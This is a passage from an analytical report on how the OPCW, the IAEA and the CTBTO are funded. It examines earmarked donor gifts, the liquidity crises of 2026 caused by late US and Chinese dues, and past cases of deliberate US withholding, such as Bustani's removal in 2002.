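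Even this amount met resistance. In its statement to the Executive Council, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*, China called itself the second-largest payer and listed the creation of the Syria fund among its remaining concerns. It still supported adopting the budget by consensus, because it thought a vote would harm the organization, and it praised the plan to keep dues at the same nominal level in both years. China thus accepted the Syria fund, but within a budget that did not raise its dues.

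### Europe's gifts to the test-ban network

The European Union appears repeatedly in the CTBTO's list of gifts for 2025. It paid for station maintenance, software updates, training and a mentoring programme for early-career women scientists. The list does not include amounts, but in 2020 the EU approved about €6.3 million for the organization, to be spent over several years, which is small compared with the CTBTO's regular budget.

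In Indonesia, money from the EU and Italy helped restore data from two auxiliary seismic stations, which send recordings to Vienna on request. Host countries are responsible for running auxiliary stations, and many cannot easily afford repairs. A small gift can therefore pay for repairs that the CTBTO's own budget does not cover. The data also goes to Indonesian institutions and strengthens the country's tsunami warnings.

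Two donated programs help engineers find faults. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation, gave software that checks how well seismic stations can detect events, and the French atomic energy commission gave a program that assesses the quality of the stations' data. Both can show staff which stations need attention first. The savings depend on someone updating the software after the donation.

Donors are also paying for part of a 2026 exercise in Namibia in which experts rehearse an on-site inspection of a suspected nuclear test. Canada promised gamma radiation imagers and money for temporary staff, and South Korea is helping with logistics. The exercise prepares the organization for inspections it cannot carry out until the treaty enters into force. A government worried about ageing monitoring stations might have spent the money on them instead.

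### Why the November gifts could not pay the OPCW's bills

In November 2026, as the OPCW prepared to pause its operations, Spain announced a gift of €350,000 and Germany announced one of €1.4 million. Spain reserved €300,000 for the Syria missions and €50,000 for training in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to a statement on the OPCW's website reported in *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria* (Alsaidi, 2026). Germany's entire contribution went to the Syria trust fund, according to *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria* (Hadawe, 2026), which also cites the OPCW's website.

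The two gifts total €1.75 million, less than 9% of the roughly €20 million in unpaid dues that TASS reported. Even without conditions, the money would have covered only about eight days of the OPCW's spending. The conditions made it even less useful. The Egyptian news site El Balad pointed out that the gifts belonged to particular trust funds and did not cover the general operating deficit.

Suppose that, in the example budget, state B has not paid its €40 million and the organization has no general cash left. A donor then gives €3 million for travel and equipment in one country. The organization has €3 million in the bank but still cannot pay its accountants or send inspectors elsewhere.

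The gift reduces the deficit only where it replaces spending already in the regular budget. If the organization had planned to spend €500,000 of its dues on travel to that country, it could, with the donor's agreement, pay for the travel from the gift and use those dues for other bills. The deficit would then fall from €40 million to €39.5 million. The other €2.5 million of the gift would pay for additional work and leave the deficit unchanged.

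An earmarked contribution may not be enough to keep the project it funds running. The OPCW's planned pause included "activities partly funded through voluntary contributions", among them deployments to Syria, according to a staff email quoted by The Times of Israel. If dues pay for a mission's headquarters staff and a trust fund pays for its plane tickets and protective equipment, a shortage of either can stop the mission.

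Donors could drop their conditions, but that would be politically difficult. A parliament or ministry may have released the money specifically for Syria. A gift for general expenses would also partly make up for another government's unpaid dues, and taxpayers in Germany or Spain might reasonably ask why they should pay them.

### Donors' priorities

Critics of earmarking argue that it lets donors choose an organization's priorities without persuading the other members. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), a history of UN funding, the political scientist Erin Graham argues that as earmarked money grew, control passed from the bodies in which all members decide together to individual donors and their agreements with secretariats.

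For example, restoring the 31 industry inspections that the OPCW cut for 2026 would probably have cost less than €1 million. Germany's November gift was larger than that, but the OPCW could not use it for factory inspections. Donors have also given repeatedly for assistance to Ukraine. Spain contributed €200,000 for this work in 2022 (OPCW, 2022), and a later OPCW news list includes half a million euros from the Netherlands. The donors chose these purposes, which may be good uses of the money.

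The IAEA's fundraising shows a similar pull. The agency wants to attract private finance and "non-traditional donors", and the projects it highlights for partnerships deal with cancer care, food, disease, ocean pollution and women in nuclear careers. Routine inspections are harder to present to donors as new initiatives. But some governments pay for less visible needs. In 2020 Germany gave €1 million to a fund for the OPCW's security and business continuity, including its computer systems, according to the OPCW (2020).

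Donors can also change their minds quickly. In January 2025 the United States froze foreign aid, and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, reported that the freeze had disrupted its work recovering and investigating chemical weapons. The US government soon resumed payments for guards at camps holding Islamic State fighters, according to Semafor's *US funding freeze impacts Syrian chemical weapons clean-up*. This money did not go to the OPCW, but trust funds carry the same risk because members are not obliged to contribute again.

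Earmarking may also make organizations less effective. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg studied more than 7,500 development projects approved between 1990 and 2020 at the World Bank, three regional development banks, an agricultural development fund and an environmental fund. They found that earmarked funding was associated with lower cost-effectiveness and worse project performance, which they attribute to the additional reporting and supervision that donors require.

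Donors might earmark money for projects that are already difficult, which would make earmarking look worse than it is, so the researchers also used a statistical method that isolates variation in funding unrelated to a project's prospects. The result is good evidence that donor control has administrative costs. The size of those costs in verification is less clear, because building a road or a clinic differs greatly from inspecting a weapons site. They may be small for a mission with one donor and a simple report, but could be much larger for a secretariat with dozens of small grants.

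### Temporary posts

Short grants make it hard to offer long contracts. A specialist in chemical munitions may need months of training and security checks before going into the field, and is most useful after several missions. If a grant lasts only a year or two, the specialist may leave for a permanent job elsewhere.

The OPCW secretariat has been trying to resolve problems with Syria's declaration for 12 years, but donors to its Syria missions still plan over much shorter periods. In March 2026 Germany's deputy representative called on voluntary donors to help cover the trust fund's needs for that year and 2027 (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). When Estonia made a contribution, Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told donors that the work relied on "sustained financial support" (Trend, *Estonia fuels OPCW's final efforts to erase Syria's chemical arsenal*).

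These statements show that funding is uncertain, but not how many staff leave because of it. Temporary posts can make sense for temporary tasks. An organization that gave permanent contracts to everyone working on Syria might have too many munitions specialists when the destruction is finished. Short-term funding causes the most difficulty for permanent tasks such as safeguards research and nuclear security, because a secretariat has to keep renewing it.

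### Doubts about neutrality

An inspected state may suspect that inspectors work for whoever pays them. Carlson and Tilemann, both former officials, warn that extrabudgetary funding can dilute the "neutral international character" of the IAEA's work and give donors disproportionate influence. They base this judgement on experience and do not identify a case in which a donor changed an inspection result.

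The UN Special Commission, which searched for banned weapons in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, relied heavily on staff and equipment lent by governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. When the Security Council replaced the commission that year, it required the new body's staff to be UN employees. The lent staff and equipment carried more risk than cash would have, because they gave a government direct access to the inspections.

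All the donors in the table of Syria gifts belong to NATO, so an opponent could easily portray the trust fund as a Western project. But the work it pays for has broad political support. In a UN committee, 151 countries backed a resolution that welcomed Syria's cooperation with the OPCW, and Syria has given inspectors access to sites, records and witnesses.

Funding an investigation from dues does not guarantee that every member will accept it as neutral. In 2023 Russia announced that it would keep withholding the part of its dues that funds the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which names those responsible for chemical attacks. Its foreign ministry called the team illegitimate and accused it of serving the West, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Россия отказалась финансировать созданный США комитет в ОЗХО* (2023). Russia objected to the team's mandate, so a different source of money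 would probably not have satisfied Russia.

### Work that could not wait

Defenders of voluntary funding can argue that it let the OPCW act sooner in Syria. Assad fell in December 2024, but the first two-year OPCW budget prepared after his fall did not begin until January 2026. If inspectors had waited for that budget, they would have lost 13 months, during which weapons could have disappeared. The UK began committing money to the Syria trust fund in December 2024, and other donors followed.

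The OPCW's work in Syria was urgent. In March 2026 Germany expressed regret that 75 cylinders appeared to have been destroyed without verification. Syrian officials had informed the OPCW quickly and were trying to trace what had happened, but inspectors cannot easily confirm what a destroyed cylinder contained. Delay also gives armed groups more time to find abandoned weapons.

The missions produced results. In June 2026 Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions the former government had concealed. Newsday reported that in July the Executive Council restored the voting rights Syria had lost five years earlier. A few weeks later, Syria hosted the first destruction of chemical weapons under OPCW supervision since 2014. Syria's change of government mattered more than any voluntary contribution, so it is impossible to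 know how much of this would have happened without such contributions. But without them, the OPCW would have had fewer resources to take advantage of that change.

Voluntary funding let the governments that wanted faster action pay for it themselves. Members might have refused to pay for the same work through dues. They took until the 2026 budget to create a small Syria fund, and did so despite China's concerns. Voluntary funding also helped the IAEA in 2015, when it needed money for the Iran deal before members had agreed to put any of the cost into the regular budget.

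But successful fundraising can make a tight regular budget look adequate. If donors pay for each emergency, members have less reason to budget for them. Members eventually moved some of the costs of the work in both Syria and Iran into the regular budget. That gave the work a firmer legal basis and spread the expense more fairly, but also made it more dependent on every large member paying its dues.

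## How late payment stops inspections

A government that pays its dues in full can still stop inspections if the money arrives after the organization has run out of cash. The organization has to pay for salaries and plane tickets all year, and its reserves are small.

### A year in the example budget

The example organization spends €16.7 million a month. Suppose the smaller contributors pay their €110 million on 1 January as usual, but states A and B both wait until 1 October. The first payments last for:

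€110 million ÷ €16.7 million a month ≈ 6.6 months

The cash runs out shortly after the middle of July, and by the end of September the organization is €40 million short.

| Date | Dues received so far | Spending so far | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | €110 million | €50 million | €60 million |
| End of June | €110 million | €100 million | €10 million |
| End of August | €110 million | €133 million | −€23 million |
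| End of September | €110 million | €150 million | −€40 million |
| 1 October, after A and B pay | €200 million | €150 million | €50 million |
| End of December | €200 million | €200 million | 0 |

The October payments clear the €40 million in overdue bills and leave exactly enough for the last three months. The year's accounts balance, and anyone who read only them would not know that the organization had spent ten weeks without money.

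The gap arises only because both states pay late. If only A waited until October, the other members' €150 million would last nine months, and A's dues would arrive just as the cash ran out. If only B waited, the money would last until the third week of October. Each government could fairly claim that its own delay would have done no harm if the other had paid on time. But if A alone paid on 1 December instead of 1 October, the organization would be €33 million short by the end of November.

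Managers cannot close a gap this large by cutting non-staff spending. If 74% of the budget goes on staff, as at the IAEA, pay costs €12.3 million a month and everything else costs €4.3 million. Suppose managers see the problem at the end of June, with €10 million left, and stop all spending except pay. Three months of pay cost €37 million, so at the end of September they are still €27 million short. Stopping all travel, equipment purchases and outside services has saved only €13 million. Even if they had spent money only on pay since 1 January, nine months of it would have cost €111 million, more than the €110 million they had.

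They therefore need a reserve, or suppliers and staff who are willing to wait. Cancelling inspection trips, the quickest cut available, saves little.

When the money arrives in October, inspectors cannot make up all of the lost work, because they would have to fit six months of visits into three. Some visits also lose much of their value when they are delayed, because an inspector who arrives in November can see what is at a site then but has to reconstruct what was there in August.

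The managers also have to decide in June whether to keep inspecting, without knowing whether A will pay in October, in December or not at all. If they continue and the money does not come, they may be unable to pay salaries, but if they stop and it does come, they will have cancelled inspections they could have paid for.

### Why American dues arrive in autumn or later

State A's October payment follows US practice. Since the early 1980s, the United States has paid its dues to the UN and many related organizations from the following fiscal year's budget. The US federal fiscal year is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Dues for 2026 come out of the fiscal 2027 budget, which the State Department cannot spend before that date. The organization counts an October payment as nine months late, although it is on schedule under the US budget.

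To save money, the Reagan administration moved its payments past 1 October, which kept a year of dues out of the federal budget. A government can make that saving only once, and reversing it costs the same amount. Few finance officials would propose the reversal, because state A in the example would have to pay €100 million in a single budget year instead of €50 million, and the organization would do no extra work in return.

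October is only the earliest possible date, because Congress often starts a fiscal year without a full budget and passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months. For fiscal year 2026, Congress passed even the stopgap law late, on 12 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That law extended funding at 2025 levels until 30 January 2026 at the latest, and the full-year law followed on 3 February. Under the usual practice, the fiscal year 2026 budget covered the 2025 dues. By February those dues were 13 months old, and any still unpaid had become arrears.

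A government whose financial year differs from the organization's can still pay on time. Japan's financial year begins in April, and Carlson and Tilemann, in The Korea Times, name Japan among the contributors that pay the IAEA in full and on time. India's year also begins in April, but it paid its $35 million in UN dues for 2026 in February, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). Both governments set the money aside in advance.

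China's financial year is the calendar year, so its late payments need a different explanation. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, told reporters in July 2026 that China usually pays in instalments (The Straits Times, *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*, 2026). An organization can plan around instalments if it knows the dates, but it still needs enough cash to cover the gaps between them.

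### The IAEA's warning for August 2026

The IAEA was already short of cash in 2025. Director General Rafael Grossi told its Board of Governors in November that late dues had caused a "serious liquidity situation", according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). All EU members had paid in full by then.

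When the agency's budget committee examined the 2025 accounts in May 2026, the EU said that €124.2 million in dues was still outstanding, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and called the increase unprecedented (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, 2026). The statement does not name the debtors, but a full year of US dues is about €110 million at the base rate, so an unpaid US bill could account for most of the sum. The late US budget would help explain the arrears.

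The agency nevertheless used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, up from 98.2% the year before. Late dues had therefore not yet reduced its total spending, and the EU still described its overall financial health as stable. The agency had presumably covered the shortfall from its reserve and other balances, which would have left it with less money available when the 2026 dues were also late.

In June Grossi warned the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid, including those with the largest assessments, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Most members owe small sums, so the number of unpaid members has little effect on the agency's cash. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which they say have increasingly failed to pay on time.

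The August date is close to the one in the example. If the United States and China paid nothing and every other member paid on 1 January, the IAEA's dues would last until about 23 July, about three weeks before the agency expected to run out of money. The match is partly luck, because many smaller contributors had not paid either, and the secretariat may have had part-payments, old arrears or reserves to draw on. The agency would need about €166 million to keep spending at its normal rate from mid-August to the end of December. American and Chinese dues total €194 million, so prompt payment by both would have covered this.

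The agency did not shut down in August. Carlson and Tilemann wrote in September that its inspectors were still visiting Iran's Bushehr power plant and that the crisis was continuing. The agency must have received money or postponed spending, and probably did both, but Carlson and Tilemann give no amounts. They say that the uncertainty has harmful effects of its own, "including rescheduling or cancelling planned activities", but they do not count the activities or say whether any were inspections. The evidence that late dues threatened the IAEA's verification work in 2026 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced it.

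Carlson and Tilemann go further and say that the delays "amount to bullying behaviour". The timing of the payments does not establish that motive, since the United States has paid late for four decades, under presidents who liked the IAEA and others who did not. Whatever the motive, a secretariat waiting for two governments' money has reason to avoid offending either.

The secretariat had asked members to enlarge its working capital fund, and the European Union supported the proposal in May. The members will discuss how to do this in 2027, so the larger fund could not help in the summer of 2026.

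### The OPCW runs out of money

At the OPCW, late dues led to an order to stop work. As of October, the United States had paid 20% of its roughly €17 million contribution, according to Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons quoted in The Times of Israel. On Friday 20 November, the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, wrote to her staff that the problem had become "particularly acute" in recent weeks because the largest payer had not paid in full. She did not name the United States, but two other sources confirmed that it had not paid all its dues. A secretariat that had counted on an American payment in October would have faced the same shortfall.

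On Monday 23 November, Dallafior announced the €20 million gap to the yearly conference of members and said the organization had already used up its €8 million reserve. She said that without the overdue dues, the organization had to pause work from 1 December to avoid defaulting on its financial obligations, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). The order was therefore partly a warning to members, and a large payment in the last week of November might have averted the pause.

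The reserve covered about 35 days of spending, and the missing dues would have covered 88 days. If the organization had spent evenly through the year, the dues it received and its reserve would have run out around 8 November. The money lasted longer, so the organization had probably slowed its spending or delayed some bills before the announcement.

Unpaid American dues account for most of the gap. If the United States paid nothing more after October, it owed about €13.6 million, or €14.1 million if the 20% refers to its exact assessment of €17.6 million. In that case, other members owed roughly €6 million, or about a tenth of their dues. The reserve could have covered that sum, but not the American debt.

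The pause saves little money. The OPCW spends about €6.9 million in an average month. If three-quarters of that goes to staff pay, as it does at the IAEA, stopping all other spending in December would save around €1.7 million. Even with its reserve, the organization was still €12 million short. The pause conserves cash for salaries and contracts, but the rest of the gap will close only if states pay their late dues.

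Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that the shortage of money affects travel, logistics, security and equipment. It lists inspection missions, the work in Syria and investigations in Ukraine among the activities at risk, and adds that the OPCW might be unable to respond to a new emergency, for example in Sudan. It also reports Dallafior's warning that the OPCW could suspend its activities from 1 January 2027. The 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 average 17 or 18 a month. Fewer may be lost in December if inspectors have completed most of the year's visits by then.

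Syria is the most urgent case. Dallafior had visited Damascus in mid-October. A team that misses its scheduled visit there has to arrange transport, protection and access again while the weapons remain in storage.

### Late or withheld?

According to TASS (2026), Dallafior described the problem to the conference as late payment. Several observers thought it was more deliberate. Koblentz (2026) wrote in October, in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, that the United States had "halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons". In *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, a policy brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, Stricker (2026) found it odd that the government was limiting funds to two agencies that its State Department had credited with advancing American security.

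The State Department neither confirmed nor denied this. On 24 November a spokesperson said that the department had nothing to say about specific payments to the OPCW, and that the administration valued the organization's mission and expected it to manage its budget efficiently and effectively, according to *Opzione per Armi Chimiche Crisi Bilancio Usa Sospende Distrutti Siria* (2026), a page on the Italian news aggregator HeadTopics. The spokesperson mentioned no objection to a particular OPCW activity and set no condition for payment, whereas a government that withholds dues to obtain a change would normally say what it wants changed.

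On the other hand, a government that was waiting for its budget could have said so and given a date. The part-payment is consistent with both a delay and a decision to pay less. The distinction made no difference to the OPCW's cash in November, but it matters for 2027, because late dues eventually arrive and can pay off the overdue bills, while a withheld contribution leaves a permanent shortfall.

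The conference was due to consider changes to the 2027 budget on its first afternoon and to close on 27 November, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Reports from its opening days mention no new American payment and no agreement among the other members to cover the gap. The pause was also meant to give the secretariat time to revise its plans for 2027, when members want industry inspections to return to 241. The revised plans could include fewer inspections even if members leave the budget unchanged.

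### How long each body could last

The table applies the example to the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, on the assumption that the United States and China pay on 1 October, every other member pays on 1 January, and the organizations spend their dues evenly.

| Body | Dues from other members run out | Shortfall at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | about 23 July | €84 million |
| OPCW | about 30 July | €14 million |
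| CTBTO | about 31 July | $22 million |

The usual measure of how well members pay is the *collection rate*, the share of a year's dues that has arrived by a given date. At the CTBTO, the rate cannot exceed about 78% in a year when the United States pays nothing, or about 58% if China also pays nothing. A rate of 95% at the end of December shows that both have paid at least most of what they owe, but not when they paid. A body with that rate could still have had no cash in August and September, so the rate at the end of June would be a better warning.

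The OPCW had received about 75% of its 2026 dues by late November. If the same share were unpaid at the CTBTO, the shortfall would be about $33 million, which could delay payments to station operators and the purchase of spare parts.

### Returning money that never arrived

Late dues can also damage the following year's finances through the rule that an organization must return its surplus to members. The rule is reasonable when the work costs less than members expected, but an organization also spends less when its members have not paid.

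Suppose the managers in the example stop inspections from July to September and save €13 million. The dues arrive in October, too late to carry out the missed inspections before the year ends. The €13 million becomes a surplus, and the organization credits it to members according to their shares. State A receives €3.25 million and state B €2.6 million, so the two governments that paid late get 45% of the money their delay kept the organization from spending. If the United States pays its remaining dues in 2027, any money the OPCW saved by cancelling work in December could also become a surplus for members, unless they agree to let the organization keep it.

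The UN had a harsher rule, which required it to return the difference between its approved budget and its spending, even when it had underspent because it never received the money. Such a rule would shrink the organization in the example budget year after year. Suppose state A pays nothing for three years, the other members pay their bills in full, and the organization credits the whole difference the next year.

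| Year | Total bill to members, after credits | Dues received and spent | "Unspent" budget to be credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 million | €150 million | €50 million |
| 2 | €150 million | €112.5 million | €87.5 million |
| 3 | €112.5 million | €84.4 million | €115.6 million |

Each year the organization receives three-quarters of what it received the year before, although state A's share has stayed at 25% and nobody else has missed a payment. The credits reduce the bills of the members that do pay, so less cash comes in. In practice the decline is slower, because an organization credits the money only after it has closed its accounts, and because even the worst payers usually pay something.

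On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN no longer has to return money it did not receive, according to Kazinform's *ООН может столкнуться с нехваткой ликвидности уже в сентябре из-за долгов США и Китая* (2026). In the example, the organization would bill its members the full €200 million each year and receive €150 million, so it would still be a quarter short but would stop shrinking.

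Ramanathan also told reporters that in December the UN had refunded only the members that had paid in full, which he called common sense. This condition removes the reward for governments that do not pay, but it does little to discourage late payment, because a member that pays everything in October would still qualify.

The rule change could not bring in the missing dues. The day after the vote, Ramanathan said that the UN had no cash beyond August. Secretary-General António Guterres had warned at the start of the year that the money would run out by July, and the UN had gained the extra weeks by spending less. It planned to delay other payments so that it could hold the yearly meeting of world leaders in September. By early July, 119 of the 193 members had paid. China still owed about $428 million of its $635 million for the year. The United States had begun the year about $1.5 billion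 behind, owed another $767 million for 2026 and had paid about $160 million.

Ramanathan was sure that China would pay in full by the end of the year, probably by September, but he was only hopeful about the United States. In August, Washington planned to pay $725 million, according to a congressional document described in The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. If the UN spends its $3.45 billion regular budget evenly, the Chinese balance would cover about 45 days and the planned American payment about 77. Together they would cover about 122 days, the length of September through December. The UN would then begin 2027 with almost no cash, as Ramanathan had predicted, and would again have to wait for the two governments to pay.

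The UN said in May that the United States owed it more than $4 billion, a figure that probably includes peacekeeping, while the US government says it owes much less, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*.

The same report quotes Grossi on why Washington delays its payments. He did not find it "illogical" for a country paying 22% to 25% of the bill to question an institution whose direction it disliked, and he said that other large contributors privately agreed with much of the American criticism. He also said that members were obliged to pay their dues. He was then running for UN Secretary-General, and the United States can veto candidates, so he had good reason to be tactful. But his agency had warned two months earlier that it was running out of cash, partly because of late American dues.

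## Deliberate withholding by major contributors

Before the United States pays a verification organization, the president must request the money, Congress must approve it and the State Department must order the payment. Any of the three can hold the money back for its own reasons. In 2026 the OPCW knew that most of its American dues were missing, but it did not know what would get the United States to pay. In older disputes Washington usually stated a demand, which makes it easier to judge what withholding achieved.

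### From the president's request to the payment

The president's request is only a proposal. Congress decides how much money to put into accounts, each for a different purpose. American dues to more than 40 organizations, including the IAEA and the OPCW, come from an account called Contributions to International Organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's budget guide *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). A second account covers UN peacekeeping.

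The United States makes voluntary contributions from other accounts. It supported the OPCW's Syria missions mainly from its account for nonproliferation, anti-terrorism and demining. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) puts voluntary American contributions to the OPCW from this account at $10.3 million in fiscal year 2019, when American dues and related inspection charges came to $16.9 million. American dues to the CTBTO also come from this account, so they compete for money with programmes such as mine clearance.

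Congress normally approves a single total for the dues account and leaves the State Department to divide it. The executive branch often does so with little or no consultation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). Officials can therefore pay one organization and delay paying another without a new vote in Congress.

The president can also try to cancel money that Congress has already approved, which is called a *rescission*. In July 2025 Congress agreed to rescind $201.8 million from the dues account. In late August the president proposed cancelling about $520 million more. A 1974 law lets him hold such money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal, but the fiscal year was due to end before then. Critics call a proposal made this late a *pocket rescission*, because the money can expire without Congress agreeing to cancel it.

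Some money remains available after a delay. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) lists $33 million carried forward into that year's $1.58 billion plan for the dues account.

Officials can also use paperwork to withhold money. In 2018 Mari Stull, a political appointee at the State Department, suggested burdening unwanted UN programmes with accounting and reporting requirements so that funding from Congress would not reach them, according to Foreign Policy's *Trump Stealthily Seeks to Choke Off Funding to U.N. Programs* (2018). Her colleagues gave up most of the plan when the fiscal year ended. They still intended to withhold more than $25 million from UN human rights work, including over $7 million in dues.

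After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, some influential members of the US Congress wanted to block extra money for the IAEA's monitoring there, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington.

### Laws that block payments

American law forbids some payments even if the State Department wants to make them. In 1994 Congress capped the American share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN now assesses the United States at 26.15%. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, the difference is about $62 million a year. Unless Congress waives the cap, American arrears grow by this amount every year without any new decision.

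Two other laws, from 1990 and 1994, forbid funding for UN agencies and affiliated bodies that admit Palestine as a member state. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the laws applied and the United States immediately stopped paying its 22% share, around $80 million a year. Palestine is still a member, while the United States returned in 2023 owing more than $600 million and has since decided to leave again.

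The laws gave the US government no room to bargain once UNESCO had voted. They may have worked better as a deterrent, since the Palestinians did not later join most of the other large UN agencies. But once someone ignores such a threat, it has failed, and the organization loses the money indefinitely.

Palestine also joined the chemical weapons treaty, in 2018, but the United States kept paying the OPCW. US payments were $16.9 million for 2019 and $17.4 million for 2020, including inspection charges. They probably continued because the OPCW is an independent organization with a UN cooperation agreement, not a UN agency. An organization's legal form can therefore determine whether a law written for other bodies cuts off a quarter of its income.

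Congress added a milder condition in its funding law for fiscal year 2026. The law withholds 10% of the American contribution to the UN or any UN agency until the State Department confirms that the body is taking steps against anti-Israel bias and antisemitism, vetting staff for ties to terrorism and telling donors about diverted funds, according to Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism* (2026). The House of Representatives had wanted to end all funding for the UN's regular budget.

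If state A in the example budget applied such a rule, it would hold back €5 million, enough to fund nine days of the organization's work. The organization could cover the gap with a small reserve, and it would know exactly what it had to do to get the money.

### The three bodies in the 2026 and 2027 budgets

In January 2026 the United States announced that it was ending support for 66 international organizations, 31 of them in the UN system. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to i24NEWS's *Trump Administration cuts funding to 66 international organizations*. The list included the UN's register of conventional arms sales, but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the CTBTO.

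The administration also treated nuclear verification as worth funding in its budget requests. For fiscal year 2026, it requested only $263.8 million for the dues account, 83% less than Congress had first approved for 2025, but named the IAEA among the organizations it wanted to fund. Congress approved $1.39 billion, more than five times the request.

For 2027 the administration asked for $292.4 million for seven organizations, including the IAEA and NATO, that it says "directly advance U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability". These details come from *Proposed cuts to diplomacy and international assistance out of step*, a critique by USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for American diplomacy and aid. Stricker quotes the same phrase about two nonproliferation agencies, so the OPCW is probably also among the seven.

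The request would be large enough to cover American dues to both the IAEA and the OPCW. At the exchange rate in Deutsch's report, these total about $138 million a year, a little under half of the request. American dues to the CTBTO do not depend on this request because they come from the nonproliferation account.

In July 2026 the House passed a bill that provides a combined $799.7 million for dues and peacekeeping, 69.5% less than in 2026, and again nothing for the UN's regular budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Bill Floor Summary* says the bill ends contributions to organizations that are "wasteful and antithetical to American values". The House and Senate had not agreed on a full-year budget by October, so a stopgap law keeps most spending near 2026 levels until 11 December.

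The stopgap law may explain why the United States had paid only part of its OPCW dues by mid-October. In late September, a group of experts wrote that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for 2026. By mid-October, after the new fiscal year had begun, it had paid about 20% of its dues. The stopgap law covers the first 72 days of that fiscal year, or 19.7% of it, and departments normally receive money under such a law in proportion to the days it covers. The State Department may have paid the OPCW the same proportion.

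If so, more money should follow once Congress extends the funding. But the match could be a coincidence, and lack of money is a weak excuse. At 2026 levels, 72 days of funding for the dues account is about $274 million, while the OPCW's whole bill is around $19 million. The State Department could probably have paid that bill in full by delaying its payment to another organization.

The department told The Washington Post in October that it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can spend American taxpayers' money responsibly, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. This gives the OPCW no target to meet, although it sounds like a condition.

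### Israel's credentials at the IAEA, 1982–83

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. At the agency's General Conference in September 1982, Arab states and their supporters tried and failed to suspend Israel from membership, then won a vote, 41 to 39, to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and withheld the rest of its dues for the year. It was paying about a quarter of the agency's budget, so a full year's dues were roughly $20 million.

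Congress then made payment conditional on confirmation that Israel could take part fully in the agency's work. Director General Hans Blix gave that assurance in February 1983, and the United States returned after an absence of about five months.

Washington got what it asked for, but the demand was unusually easy to meet. The vote had come at the end of the conference and affected Israel's credentials only for that session. Israel had remained a member throughout, so Blix only had to confirm the existing legal position, without changing a rule, closing a programme or reversing an inspection finding. The withholding probably had more effect as a warning about the next conference, where Israel took its seat, because members who wanted to expel Israel now knew that doing so could cost the agency US funding.

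### The removal of José Bustani, 2002

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. Members reappointed him unanimously in 2000 for a term ending in 2005. Early in 2002 the United States began pressing him to leave, accusing him of mismanaging finances, damaging staff morale and taking initiatives that members had not approved. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Joining would have required Iraq to accept OPCW inspections while Washington was making the case for war.

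Money was part of the pressure, because diplomats feared that the United States would stop paying if Bustani stayed. The US share was 22% of a budget of about €62 million, or close to €14 million. The OPCW was already short of cash and had cut back its inspections in 2001.

The United States first asked Brazil to recall Bustani, without success. A motion of no confidence then failed to win the required two-thirds majority in the Executive Council. At a special conference in April 2002, members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. American officials were also lobbying governments directly, so the effect of the financial threat is hard to separate from that of ordinary diplomacy. The many abstentions suggest that members did not want to defend either Bustani or the way the United States was removing him.

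Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It found the reasons given too vague and held that members could not remove the head of an independent secretariat at will. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages.

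José Bustani did not get his job back. A new Director-General had already been in office for a year, and the OPCW paid Bustani's compensation from its own funds, which spread the cost across all its members. The United States had therefore secured his removal at almost no expense to itself, and later heads of the OPCW had reason to fear the same pressure.

### On-site inspections at the CTBTO

George W. Bush's administration opposed the nuclear test-ban treaty but still wanted the data from its monitoring stations. From 2002 it withheld about $800,000 a year, the part of its dues that would have paid for on-site inspections, because it doubted the inspections would be effective, according to The Washington Times (2007).

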